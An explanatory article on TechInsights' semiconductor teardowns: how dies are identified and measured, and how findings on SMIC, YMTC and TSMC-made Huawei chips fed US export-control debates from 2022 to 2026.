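# TechInsights: chip teardowns and their role in AI export-control debates

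## The company and how it identifies a chip's maker

TechInsights, a company in Ottawa, Canada, takes electronic products apart, a process called a teardown, and sells reports on what the chips inside contain, how they work and who made them. For most of its history it worked for chipmakers and patent lawyers and received little public attention. That changed after 2022, when the United States tightened its limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China may buy. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, designs its own phone and AI processors but discloses little about who makes them. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chip manufacturer, discloses no more. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from people who obtained the products and cut them open. TechInsights found a Chinese-made 7nm processor in a Huawei phone in 2023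 and Taiwanese-made silicon in a Huawei AI processor in 2024. Both findings became part of the debate over whether the US controls work, and China has since blacklisted the company.

### From patent evidence to market intelligence

TechInsights began inside MOSAID, an Ottawa technology firm that was already dissecting memory chips in the 1980s, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*. In 1989 MOSAID spun the group off as Semiconductor Insights, which later took the name TechInsights. The new firm at first did custom projects for individual clients. As analysis from these projects accumulated, it began reselling it to other customers as reports, according to TechInsights.

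TechInsights' main competitor was Chipworks, also of Ottawa. The two firms announced on 2 June 2016 that they would merge under the TechInsights name, and they finished unifying in 2017. TechInsights (2016) said in the merger statement that the two firms' clients included 37 of the 50 largest owners of US patents. Patent owners need chip teardowns because a company that suspects a rival of copying its transistor design has to produce physical evidence, such as a magnified cross-section of the rival's chip.

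Chipmakers buy the reports to study competitors. Oakley Capital Investments' *Acquisition of TechInsights* (2017), a notice to shareholders, listed the ten largest semiconductor companies among the customers and put TechInsights' combined revenue for 2016 at about US$45 million. The notice announced that a fund run by the private-equity firm Oakley Capital would buy a majority of TechInsights, which was then part of AXIO Group. Oakley pushed the company from one-off projects towards subscriptions. The extent of that shift is a little unclear because Oakley Capital's *TechInsights*, a page on the investment, gives the recurring share of revenue as 80% in one place and 65% in another.

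Oakley is still the majority owner of TechInsights, through a different fund. CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021) announced the transfer between funds in December 2021, with CVC Growth Funds, another private-equity investor, investing alongside Oakley. The deal closed in March 2022. A further sale may be under way. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the owners were selling, but the report comes from a competitor, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that announced its own teardown laboratory in the same article.

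Under these owners TechInsights also expanded into market research by buying other firms. CVC's *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics* (2022) announced the purchase of a Boston firm that covers phones, wireless and cars. In December of that year TechInsights (2022) added IC Knowledge, which models what chips cost to make, and called it the fifth such acquisition in less than two years. The other three were VLSI Research, The Linley Group and The McClean Report. TechInsights therefore now publishes both its laboratory's measurements and analysts' estimates of shipments, costs or future output under one name.

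Investors and governments pay for both kinds. TechInsights has a product line for governments, which it advertises as support for national security, regulatory compliance and policy development. In April 2025 it hired Dan Kim to lead its work with corporate and government customers (TechInsights, 2025). Kim had been chief economist of the US Commerce Department's chip subsidy programme, and had earlier advised the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that writes and enforces export controls.

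### Dies, foundries and node names

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant seals one or more dies into the black case that most people call a chip. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designs the circuits and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and SMIC is its Chinese counterpart.

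Since September 2020 TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. Until then Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5nm process. It therefore matters which company made a new Huawei die. A die made by SMIC shows what Chinese industry can do under the controls, while one made by TSMC raises the question of when TSMC made it and for which customer.

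Foundries sell their manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, such as 7nm and 5nm. These names once had some connection with transistor size, but the numbers no longer match any particular dimension on the chip. SMIC's most recent process, N+3, belongs to the 7nm generation, yet Ahmad and Wagner measured its tightest wires at 32.5 nm from one to the next, compared with 36 nm in a current Intel processor made on 18A, a process named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. By their calculation, N+3 still packs 38% fewer transistors into a given area than Intel's densest version of 18A, because density depends on more than the wire spacing in one layer.

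Tight spacing is hard to print. Lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains that ASML may not sell EUV machines to China, only older DUV systems.

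A factory without EUV can still make lines finer than its machines can print. It prints a coarse set of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and etches the ridges away, which leaves two lines of film for every ridge. Repeating the process gives four lines per ridge. The fins in SMIC's N+3 stand about 32 nm apart, which Ahmad and Wagner explain as a pattern printed at a spacing of 128 nm and divided by four. Each repetition adds steps, cost and chances for layers to be misaligned.

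### From the package to the cross-section

A teardown begins with a purchase. Phones and laptops are easy to get, while processors for data centres seldom reach a shop.

The analysts first read the outside of the package, which usually carries part numbers and a code for the week of assembly. In one recent Huawei phone, SemiAnalysis found a memory package with a code for week 45 of 2025. The silicon itself can also carry useful marks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* describes a processor whose package bore the designations Hi36C0 and GFCV110, familiar from an earlier model, while the die carried a new one, WH231203. Such marks are easy to collect but somewhat weak as evidence, because a manufacturer can print what it likes on a package, and an assembly date shows only that the die had left the foundry by then.

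Next, the analysts remove the package. TechInsights' *New Lab Investments Bringing us to the Future of Reverse Engineering* lists mechanical and chemical tools for removing material, and optical cameras, electron beams and ion beams for making images. The analysts then photograph the exposed die and measure its edges. The result depends on which boundary they use. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives one phone processor as 10.50 by 10.23 mm, or 107 mm², inside the protective seal around the circuit, and as 10.66 by 10.39 mm, nearly 111 mm², for the whole piece of silicon. The photograph also shows the layout of the processor cores, graphics units and memory blocks, which experienced analysts can compare with earlier designs.

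The transistors are too small for an optical camera, so the laboratory cuts thin slices through the die and examines them with an electron microscope. In a modern transistor, current runs along a thin upright ridge of silicon called the fin, and a strip of metal across the fin, called the gate, switches the current on and off. Layers of wiring lie above the transistors. A slice across the fins shows their profile and spacing, along with one set of wires, and a slice at right angles shows the gates and the wires that run the other way. From these images, the analysts measure pitches, the distances from one feature to the next of the same kind. They identify the materials from the X-rays that the sample gives off under the electron beam.

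This work requires great precision. As early as 2010, James, then at Chipworks, wrote in *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale* that essential features of a chip had become measurable on the atomic scale. Mistakes are also possible. The SemiAnalysis team cut into what they thought was the graphics unit of a Huawei chip and found a strange pattern of alternating groups of three and five fins. X-ray analysis showed that they had missed the logic and cut into the memory beside it.

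The last step is to compare the chip with processes that the laboratory has measured before, so a large archive matters as much as a good microscope. The laboratory infers the maker and the process generation separately. For the 107 mm² processor, TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. It inferred the generation from the dimensions, which were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process and larger than those of the 5nm processes it had on file; the gate, fin and metal pitches fitted 7nm. Yole Group, a French research firm with its own teardown business, reached the same conclusion about the foundry and process in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, although its analyst wrote that the team had "assumed" it.

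TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes the process as one without EUV, a popular conclusion that the images alone do not establish. A cross-section can show that a factory divided a coarse pattern into two or four, because the divided lines alternate slightly in width. It does not directly show the wavelength of the light, and Ahmad and Wagner decline to assign any layer to EUV on such evidence. The case that SMIC works without EUV is good, but it combines laboratory signs of repeated patterning with evidence from trade records that nobody may sell SMIC the machines.

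TechInsights published its first identification of that phone processor within about a day. But the company tells prospective customers in *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* that a high-level teardown may take weeks, and that tracing a complete circuit down to its transistors can take several months.

### From pitches to density

Pitches allow a fair comparison between foundries because they can be used to estimate how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. Designers build logic out of standard cells, which are small blocks of equal height arranged in rows. One of the simplest is a two-input NAND gate, which contains four transistors. It is three gate pitches wide, with two for its gates and one for the gap that isolates it from its neighbour.

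The Helio G99, a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, can serve as an example. TSMC makes it on N6, a refined member of the 7nm generation, and Ahmad and Wagner report a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. The area of the cell is then

3 × 57 nm × 240 nm = 41,040 nm²,

and four transistors in that area come to about 97 million per mm².

An analyst has to look at the gaps between cells as well as the two pitches. Older processes use a wider gap, which would make the same cell four pitches wide and cut the density to about 73 million transistors per mm². Real circuits also contain larger cells, so a common yardstick, the Bohr metric, gives the NAND gate a weight of 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, a weight of 40%. On that measure, SemiAnalysis puts N6 at 107.7 million and SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million. The two processes have the same gate pitch, so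 the 5% difference comes from SMIC's shorter cell, 228 nm against 240 nm.

These figures are upper limits because they describe cells in perfect rows, and no finished chip consists only of such rows. In the largest cache of the Huawei processor that SemiAnalysis examined, memory density was 66% of the theoretical maximum.

### What the laboratory cannot measure

A teardown cannot reveal a manufacturing process's yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Teardowns examine working chips, and nothing in a working chip shows how many failed dies the foundry threw away. This is a serious gap, because yield largely determines whether a process is commercially viable.

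The simplest model of yield is

Y = exp(−D × A),

where D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. D × A is the number of defects to expect on one die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none. The defect densities in this table are assumptions for the sake of illustration, not estimates for any foundry.

| Die area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
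|---|---|---|
| 19 mm² (a small single-purpose chip) | 91% | 98% |
| 107 mm² (a phone processor) | 59% | 90% |
| 665 mm² (a large AI processor) | 4% | 51% |

A poor process yields almost as well as a good one on small dies, but far worse on large dies. Ignoring waste at the rim, a 300 mm wafer holds about 106 dies of 665 mm², of which roughly 4 would work at the higher defect density and 55 at the lower. The model underestimates the usable output of large processors, since designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. It still explains why a good small chip from a new process is weak evidence that the same factory can supply AI processors in quantity.

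TechInsights judges yield from the chip structure it sees. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes the company's view that N+3 "is expected to face significant yield challenges" because SMIC prints very tight wires with repeated DUV exposures. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't give a yield percentage.

Analysts can only estimate a chip's cost. They feed the die area and the reconstructed manufacturing steps into a model, which also needs a yield, and they have to guess the yield. Output is even harder to determine from a teardown, because one phone is evidence of only one working die. Estimates of monthly production have to come from equipment sales, shipments or informants. Analysts also can't tell from examining a die how it reached its buyer. When TechInsights identified TSMC's work in Huawei's Ascend AI processor, it could not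 determine from the silicon who had placed the order.

A single device may not be typical of its model, because manufacturers often buy the same part from several suppliers. Yole found that Huawei used memory from both SK Hynix and Samsung in one phone model, and SemiAnalysis found Samsung packages in some units of a later model and Chinese ones in others. A laboratory that opened one phone would have reported one supplier. Measurements inside the die also come from a small sample, since analysts examine only a few cuts through a chip with billions of transistors. For this reason, Ahmad and Wagner ask readers to treat their smallest dimensions as approximate, and trust the differences between two chips more than the absolute numbers.

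Outsiders can seldom check TechInsights' findings themselves because the company sells its full reports to subscribers. Everyone else sees a press release, a summary or a news story based on them. For example, the public description of the process-flow report on Huawei's phone processor mentions a spreadsheet with hundreds of manufacturing steps, but only customers get the spreadsheet. Rival laboratories provide some check, though SemiAnalysis also keeps part of its work behind a paywall.

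### A worked case: the Kirin 9006C

In January 2024, TechInsights used its method to identify the maker of the Kirin 9006C, a 5nm processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop. SMIC had surprised many observers with its 7nm phone processor only months earlier, and some industry experts speculated that it had now reached 5nm by working around US sanctions. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found that the chip was made in Taiwan. Bloomberg's report appeared in the South China Morning Post as *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China*.

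Of the two plausible makers, the evidence clearly favoured TSMC. The package carried a date code for week 35 of 2020, in late August, shortly before the licence requirement cut Huawei off from TSMC. It also resembled the package of the Kirin 9000, the phone processor that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process that year. The date code alone would have left some doubt, as any such mark does, but the die settled the question. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that it had the same process node and the same stack of metal layers as the Kirin 9000, which the company had already analysed. A different foundry might match one pitch by coincidence or imitation, but it is much less likely to have matched the dimensions and the whole arrangement of wiring, on a process that nobody had ever seen it use, and then put a false date on the package.

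TechInsights identified TSMC as the chip's maker "with high confidence". Huawei and TSMC gave Bloomberg no comment. The finding removed the only evidence then available for a Chinese 5nm process, but it did not show that SMIC had none in development. It also meant that Huawei was selling new laptops with processors more than three years old. Nobody could estimate from a single laptop how many more of these processors Huawei had in stock.

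## Chinese-made chips and the first reactions in Washington, 2022 to 2023

A Chinese 5nm chip seemed plausible in January 2024 because Chinese factories had already beaten expectations several times. In the previous eighteen months, TechInsights had found a 7nm-generation SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine, record-setting flash memory in a Chinese storage drive, and a SMIC-made processor in Huawei's flagship phone. Washington tightened its controls over the same period, but for most of the new restrictions there is little evidence that the teardowns caused them.

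### A Bitcoin-mining chip, July 2022

Until the summer of 2022, the most advanced SMIC process that TechInsights had seen was 14nm, according to the company's *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*. To keep SMIC from going much further, the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List in December 2020. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. Under the terms quoted by Asia Times, licence applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below faced a presumption of denial. In practice this kept SMIC from getting EUV machines, but SMIC still received plenty of other equipment.

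In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" for a mining chip. The seller, MinerVa, was an obscure firm registered in Canada with Chinese directors. The die reportedly measured only 4.6 by 4.2 mm, or about 19 mm². According to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, the chip had been shipping since July 2021, and TechInsights thought from its first images that the process was "a close copy" of TSMC's. That phrase attracted attention because TSMC had twice sued SMIC for copying its technology. A cross-section can show that two processes are similar, but not how the second foundry obtained its process.

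The news was also older than the headlines suggested. Asia Times found that ComputeNorth, a data-centre company in Minnesota, had advertised the same miner in April 2021 as using "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". TechInsights provided physical evidence for that claim.

A Bitcoin miner is an easy first product for a new process. It repeats one short calculation on a small piece of data, so the designer can fill the die with copies of a single logic block and needs hardly any memory. A phone or AI processor needs millions of memory cells, called bit cells, on the die to keep data close to the cores. Each bit cell usually has six transistors packed more tightly than in ordinary logic, and a foundry has to develop these cells separately. According to *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, TechInsights reserved "true 7nm" for processes that had shrunk both the logic and the bit cells. TechInsights described the miner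 as a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to such a process.

TechInsights then compared the chip directly with TSMC's version. *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* replaced the earlier "appears" with a firm statement that SMIC had used 7nm technology, and reported "many similarities" between the two processes. This strengthened the evidence on dimensions, but the chip had too little memory to prove that SMIC could make a full processor. The title also overstates the text, which claims only that SMIC lacked the most advanced Western equipment. SMIC did lack that equipment, but it had much of the rest.

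Some observers were unimpressed. eeNews Europe argued that SMIC's process after 14nm was generally thought to be closer to 10nm than to 7nm, and that an embargo limited to EUV would never have stopped the company from reaching 7nm, only from going beyond it. The second point is strong because TSMC and Samsung had already made 7nm chips with DUV machines in 2018 and 2019, and SMIC was using the same method.

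The United States was by then pressing for limits on DUV machines as well. On 7 October 2022 it introduced much broader controls that restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China and of tools to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The mining chip preceded these controls by under three months and gave their supporters a useful example, but the campaign for tighter limits on equipment was already under way.

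### YMTC's flash memory and the Entity List, 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC), a state-owned company founded in 2016, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. It entered a market with six established producers. Choe (2023), a memory specialist at TechInsights, recalls in *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0* that people expected YMTC to rank seventh at best and to supply simple products such as USB drives. Choe called that prediction "completely wrong".

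Flash makers add capacity by stacking memory cells vertically. They deposit a tall stack of thin films, etch narrow holes down through it, and line the holes with material that can hold an electric charge. A storage cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer, so a taller stack holds more data without printing smaller features. YMTC makes the memory stack on one wafer and its control circuits on another, then bonds the two, a method it calls Xtacking. Tan (2022) writes in *YMTC’s Xtacking 3.0* that using separate wafers leaves more of the chip's area for memory and shortens development.

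YMTC announced a 232-layer version in 2022. In early November, TechInsights bought two models of a drive that YMTC had advertised as containing the new memory, but Tan reported that the dies inside had only 128 layers. Later that month, TechInsights found the new chip in the 2-terabyte CC700, a drive from Hiksemi, a brand of the Chinese surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

Choe counted 253 gates in the stack, of which 232 were storage layers. The die held 15.03 gigabits per mm², compared with 8.48 for YMTC's 128-layer chip and 14.6 for a 232-layer chip from the American company Micron. TechInsights' *YMTC’s Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) called the chip the first flash memory on the market with more than 200 layers. The claim was based on what TechInsights' buyers had managed to find. Micron had announced 232-layer products in the summer and was starting to ship them, and TechInsights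 had one in its laboratory by March 2023.

The chip was strong evidence of YMTC's skill, but it had little to do with the limits on lithography, because flash production does not need EUV. Restrictions on the tools that deposit the films and etch the holes matter more to YMTC, and American companies are leading suppliers of these tools.

About three weeks later, on 16 December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added YMTC to the Entity List. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), BIS based the decision on "information indicating" a risk that YMTC would divert goods to listed companies, including Huawei and Hikvision. The document did not mention layer counts or technical leadership, and it cited no teardown.

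An earlier TechInsights report fits this reasoning much better. In April 2022 the Financial Times (2022) reported that the White House and the Commerce Department had copies of the report, which covered YMTC memory chips in Huawei's Enjoy 20e phone. A US official said that BIS had received a "credible" report from TechInsights. YMTC had made the chips in February 2021, six months after the United States extended its ban on supplying Huawei to cover foreign companies that used US technology.

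The finding was hard to use in a prosecution. BIS would have had to establish that YMTC knew its chips were going to Huawei, which is difficult for a standard part that anyone can buy off the shelf. A teardown cannot show what the seller knew. A second official told the newspaper that YMTC seemed to have broken the rule but that punishing it would be a "political call". An Entity List decision requires less proof, because the agencies involved need only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk. YMTC memory in a Huawei phone would be useful evidence for that decision.

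Political pressure had also built up before the 232-layer chip appeared. *U.S. senators Schumer, Warner join calls to blacklist Chinese chipmaker YMTC* (Freifeld, 2022) reported a letter of 28 July in which senators from both parties warned that failure to list YMTC would let China "supply sanctioned parties". The Hiksemi drive later provided an example involving Hikvision, but very late in the process. The phone report probably contributed to the listing, but this is an inference because BIS did not say what information it used. For the 232-layer teardown, even the circumstantial evidence is weak.

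The listing barred suppliers from sending YMTC US goods without a licence, which was hard to get. TechInsights had predicted that sanctions would slow YMTC down. Yet in October 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that TechInsights had found a newer YMTC chip, which it called the "world's most advanced" chip of its type known to be in a consumer device. The drive containing it had gone on sale in July, seven months after the listing. YMTC could have developed the chip with equipment it already owned, so the finding is poor evidence about the listing's longer-term effect.

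### The Kirin 9000S, September 2023

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in China. The company advertised the phone's satellite calls but disclosed nothing about its processor. Buyers soon posted tests that showed 5G speeds. This was surprising because US restrictions had reduced Huawei to small batches of 5G phones with stockpiled chips. However, research firms had said in July that they expected Huawei to return to 5G by the end of the year with chips from SMIC, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

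TechInsights placed the processor, the Kirin 9000S, between 14nm and 5nm and identified its process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7nm process. The die was 107 mm², slightly larger than the 105 mm² TechInsights gave for its TSMC-made predecessor, the Kirin 9000. Because a 7nm process packs transistors less densely than a 5nm one, Huawei probably had to use fewer transistors than it had three years earlier.

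The Kirin filled the gap that the mining chip had left. It is a system-on-chip, which combines processor cores, graphics, shared memory and many other functions on one die. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes it as the company's first sighting of a Chinese process this advanced that worked without EUV and supported every element of such a chip, including the memory's bit cells. The die was also more than five times as large as the miner's, so random defects would spoil a much larger share of the output, and SMIC had to make enough working chips for a mass-market phone.

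Fortune (2024) reported that 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros were sold in the first six weeks. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 660 dies of this size, ignoring the rim, so those phones would have needed about 2,400 wafers if every die worked and about 4,100 if only 59% did. That is real production rather than a laboratory demonstration, but it does not show that the process made commercial sense, because a state-backed foundry could produce a few thousand wafers at a loss.

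### The argument in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published a letter of 14 September from ten Republican committee and subcommittee leaders to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. They argued that because US technology is so common in chipmaking, a 7nm Huawei chip from SMIC suggested a violation of the controls. They demanded that the government revoke every licence for the two companies, deny new ones, and put all their subsidiaries on the Entity List. They also wanted sanctions to cut both firms off from the US financial system, a ban on imports of SMIC's chips, and criminal charges against executives. The letter's footnotes on the phone cite news stories and a White House briefing but not TechInsights, whose finding presumably reached the committees through the press.

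Five days later Raimondo testified before the House Science Committee. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told her that the phone's launch during her trip had "bushwhacked" her and proved that China had reached 7nm. Raimondo said that she had been upset by the announcement and that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She did not dispute that the chip existed or that SMIC had made it. She promised that her department would investigate any credible evidence that a company had evaded the controls.

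On 4 October, Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" (Lim 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). She asked for "different tools" and, according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*, more resources for enforcement. Two committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, saw a change of mind and asked for a classified briefing on the intelligence behind it (McCaul and Gallagher 2023). But her two statements are compatible, because a chip can be a disturbing sign of ability even when nobody knows whether its maker can produce it in quantity.

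McCaul and Gallagher blamed the officials who wrote the rules and granted the licences, rather than the idea of export controls. "Export controls are not failing national security", they wrote. Asia Times had already concluded from the mining chip that Washington was acting too late. People who agreed that the controls had failed could thus disagree on whether to tighten them.

The alternative reading was that the controls had made Chinese progress slow and expensive. SMIC reached this stage about five years after TSMC, and it had to use repeated DUV exposures where its leading rivals had moved to EUV. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), a commentary on the October rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the choice between the readings depend on whether China could make 7nm chips efficiently and in volume. If it could, the controls had lost much of their force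 at that node; if not, they were still raising its costs.

A teardown could not settle this, because it reveals neither yield nor monthly output. It did disprove any claim that the controls had kept China from making 7nm chips at all. Reuters' *Probe finds Huawei, SMIC used US tech to make advanced chips* (2024) later reported that SMIC had obtained the American machinery before the October 2022 ban. In March 2024 Estevez told McCaul's committee that SMIC had "potentially" violated US controls in making the Kirin, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The evidence therefore gives some support to the complaint about gaps and enforcement, but it shows much less about what SMIC could have done under a full embargo, without foreign tools.

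### The October 2023 rules and the letters to SMIC's suppliers

When TechInsights announced its finding, its vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, predicted that the result "may likely be even greater restrictions". BIS issued new rules six weeks later, on 17 October, but much of the package predated the phone and so was not a response to the finding.

On 30 June, TechCentral's *US, the Netherlands set to hit China’s chip makers with one-two punch* (2023) reported that both governments would soon restrict further sales of chipmaking equipment. In July, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Washington planned to stop ASML from selling even older DUV machines to about half a dozen Chinese plants, including one belonging to SMIC, without US approval. CSIS traced most of the additions to the equipment list to a January 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands, and noted that Beijing had long known an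 update was coming.

The lithography provision in the final rules closely matches the July plan. BIS normally exempts a foreign-made machine from its rules if US content makes up less than a set share of its value. It removed that threshold for certain lithography machines, except where the exporting country has an equivalent control. This let Washington regulate exports of some DUV machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. A foundry without EUV needs such machines, so the provision directly affects SMIC's method, but officials had planned it before the first teardown of the Mate 60 Pro.

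The other main rule, on AI chips, introduced a limit on performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip area. It was aimed mainly at the A800 and H800, processors that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 controls. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* reports that BIS exempted certain consumer chips, including some for phones. On a call with reporters, a senior official said the update was meant to close loopholes, address "technical developments" and monitor the 2022 rule. Raimondo spoke of slowing China's work on frontier AI.

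The phrase "technical developments" is vague enough to include the Kirin. The phone may also have sped up publication or made officials less receptive to industry's objections. But neither effect appears in that account of the call, and the known plans are enough to explain the main provisions without the phone. The package also fell well short of what the committee chairs had demanded in September. It added thirteen companies to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, but did not impose the financial sanctions on Huawei and SMIC. McCaul nevertheless said that the rules "move the ball forward".

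The 2022 controls had effectively banned US sales of tools and materials to SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced plant, but suppliers with existing licences could continue. In late 2023 the Commerce Department responded to the phone much more clearly, suspending that permission in dozens of unannounced letters. *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (Alper and Freifeld, 2024) revealed the letters the following February, citing sources who said Washington was cutting off the factory after it had produced the Huawei chip. The letters stopped millions of dollars' worth of shipments from at least one supplier, Entegris, which had been selling materials and parts to the plant legally.

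The order of events suggests that the phone probably led to the letters. The phone prompted a government review of its processor, and the letters then went to suppliers of the one SMIC factory that experts thought could make the chip. How much TechInsights influenced the decision is harder to judge. It had publicly identified SMIC as the maker, a finding Alper and Freifeld cite, but the government was also making its own inquiries. McCaul called the delay in suspending the licences "negligent". Lita Shon-Roy, who heads the market research firm Techcet, estimated that a sudden loss of US supplies could interrupt the plant's production for three to nine months, depending on its stocks. She expected the plant to find most of the chemicals and parts elsewhere in Asia.

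## TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processor and the rules for foundries, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, four years after the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence. After the Kirin 9000S, most observers had assumed that SMIC also made Huawei's AI processors. Within three months of the news, the US government had rewritten its rules for foundries. This teardown had the clearest effect on policy of any up to that point, although much of the effect came through TSMC's own report to the government.

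### The Ascend 910B teardown

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card for servers, and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Huawei had published no documentation for the card or the chip, but it had reportedly been selling such systems to Chinese cloud companies, including Baidu, since 2022. TechInsights already knew SMIC's 7nm process from the Kirin, and it identified the Ascend die as made by TSMC.

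According to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Japan Times, TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing anything, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the news broke. In mid-October, BIS officials reportedly met TSMC to discuss its supply chain.

The finding became public on 22 October. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on people who described an unpublished TechInsights report, and took the finding as a sign that China still could not reliably make enough advanced chips. A teardown of perhaps a single card is weak evidence for that, because it showed that Huawei had a source other than SMIC but not how much Huawei depended on that source.

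TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had no indication that it was under investigation. Huawei denied doing business with TSMC since that date. It also denied having launched the 910B, which is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' purchase.

Heise online gave three possible explanations. Huawei might have stockpiled the dies before the cut-off, SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more precisely than anyone expected, or TSMC might still be making chips for Huawei, perhaps through a third party. A stockpile was plausible because Huawei had sold a laptop with a 2020 TSMC processor only months earlier. But the denials were also consistent with an intermediary, since TSMC could truthfully say it had not shipped to Huawei if it had shipped to somebody else.

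heise online doubted that a front company could have placed such an order without TSMC realising what it was making. TSMC had manufactured the original Ascend 910, so the new design would have had to be very different to escape notice. This is a reasonable objection, but it assumes that foundries study their customers' designs. BIS later explained that contracts may prohibit them from analysing a design file, and that performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway.

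### Sophgo's orders

A few days after the first reports, Reuters wrote that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. A chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. TSMC could find this match more easily than TechInsights because a foundry has the layout of every chip it makes and knows who ordered it. Sophgo said that it had obeyed the law and had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

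The teardown established that TSMC made the die. The match linked the die to Sophgo, a TSMC customer, but is publicly known only through unnamed sources. Nobody has publicly documented how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, who arranged the transfer, or what TSMC's staff suspected.

US politicians have since described the affair with more certainty. In a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a Huawei "front company" and wrote that it had ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Moolenaar credited TechInsights with finding the TSMC die, but he cited SemiAnalysis for the orders, not a court or an agency. His account is probably right in outline, given the match, but the letter adds no evidence about how the dies reached Huawei.

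In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC by letter, before a complete account was available, to stop shipping certain AI chips at 7nm and below to Chinese customers. The order came weeks after TSMC's notification, so the discovery very probably prompted it.

### The number of dies and the inquiry into TSMC

In March 2025 CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters the next month that nearly three million chips matched Sophgo's design and had probably ended up with Huawei. Both figures are for dies rather than finished processors, and the later Ascend 910C uses two dies.

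It is possible to check the estimates against the money. Moolenaar's letter gives the value of Sophgo's wafers as roughly $500 million, a figure taken from SemiAnalysis. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged about $9,350 for a 7nm wafer, so $10,000 is a fair round number. The compute die measures about 665 mm². A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer subtracts the waste at the rim:

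π × 150² / 665 − π × 300 / √(2 × 665) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80.

The order then comes to

$500 million / $10,000 = 50,000 wafers, and 50,000 × 80 = 4 million dies before defects.

Two million working dies would require a yield of 50%, and three million a yield of 75%. The simple yield model gives 51% at 0.1 defects per cm², and partly faulty dies would add to the usable share. Both estimates are therefore plausible. The calculation would overstate the number of dies if Sophgo had spent part of the money on its own chips.

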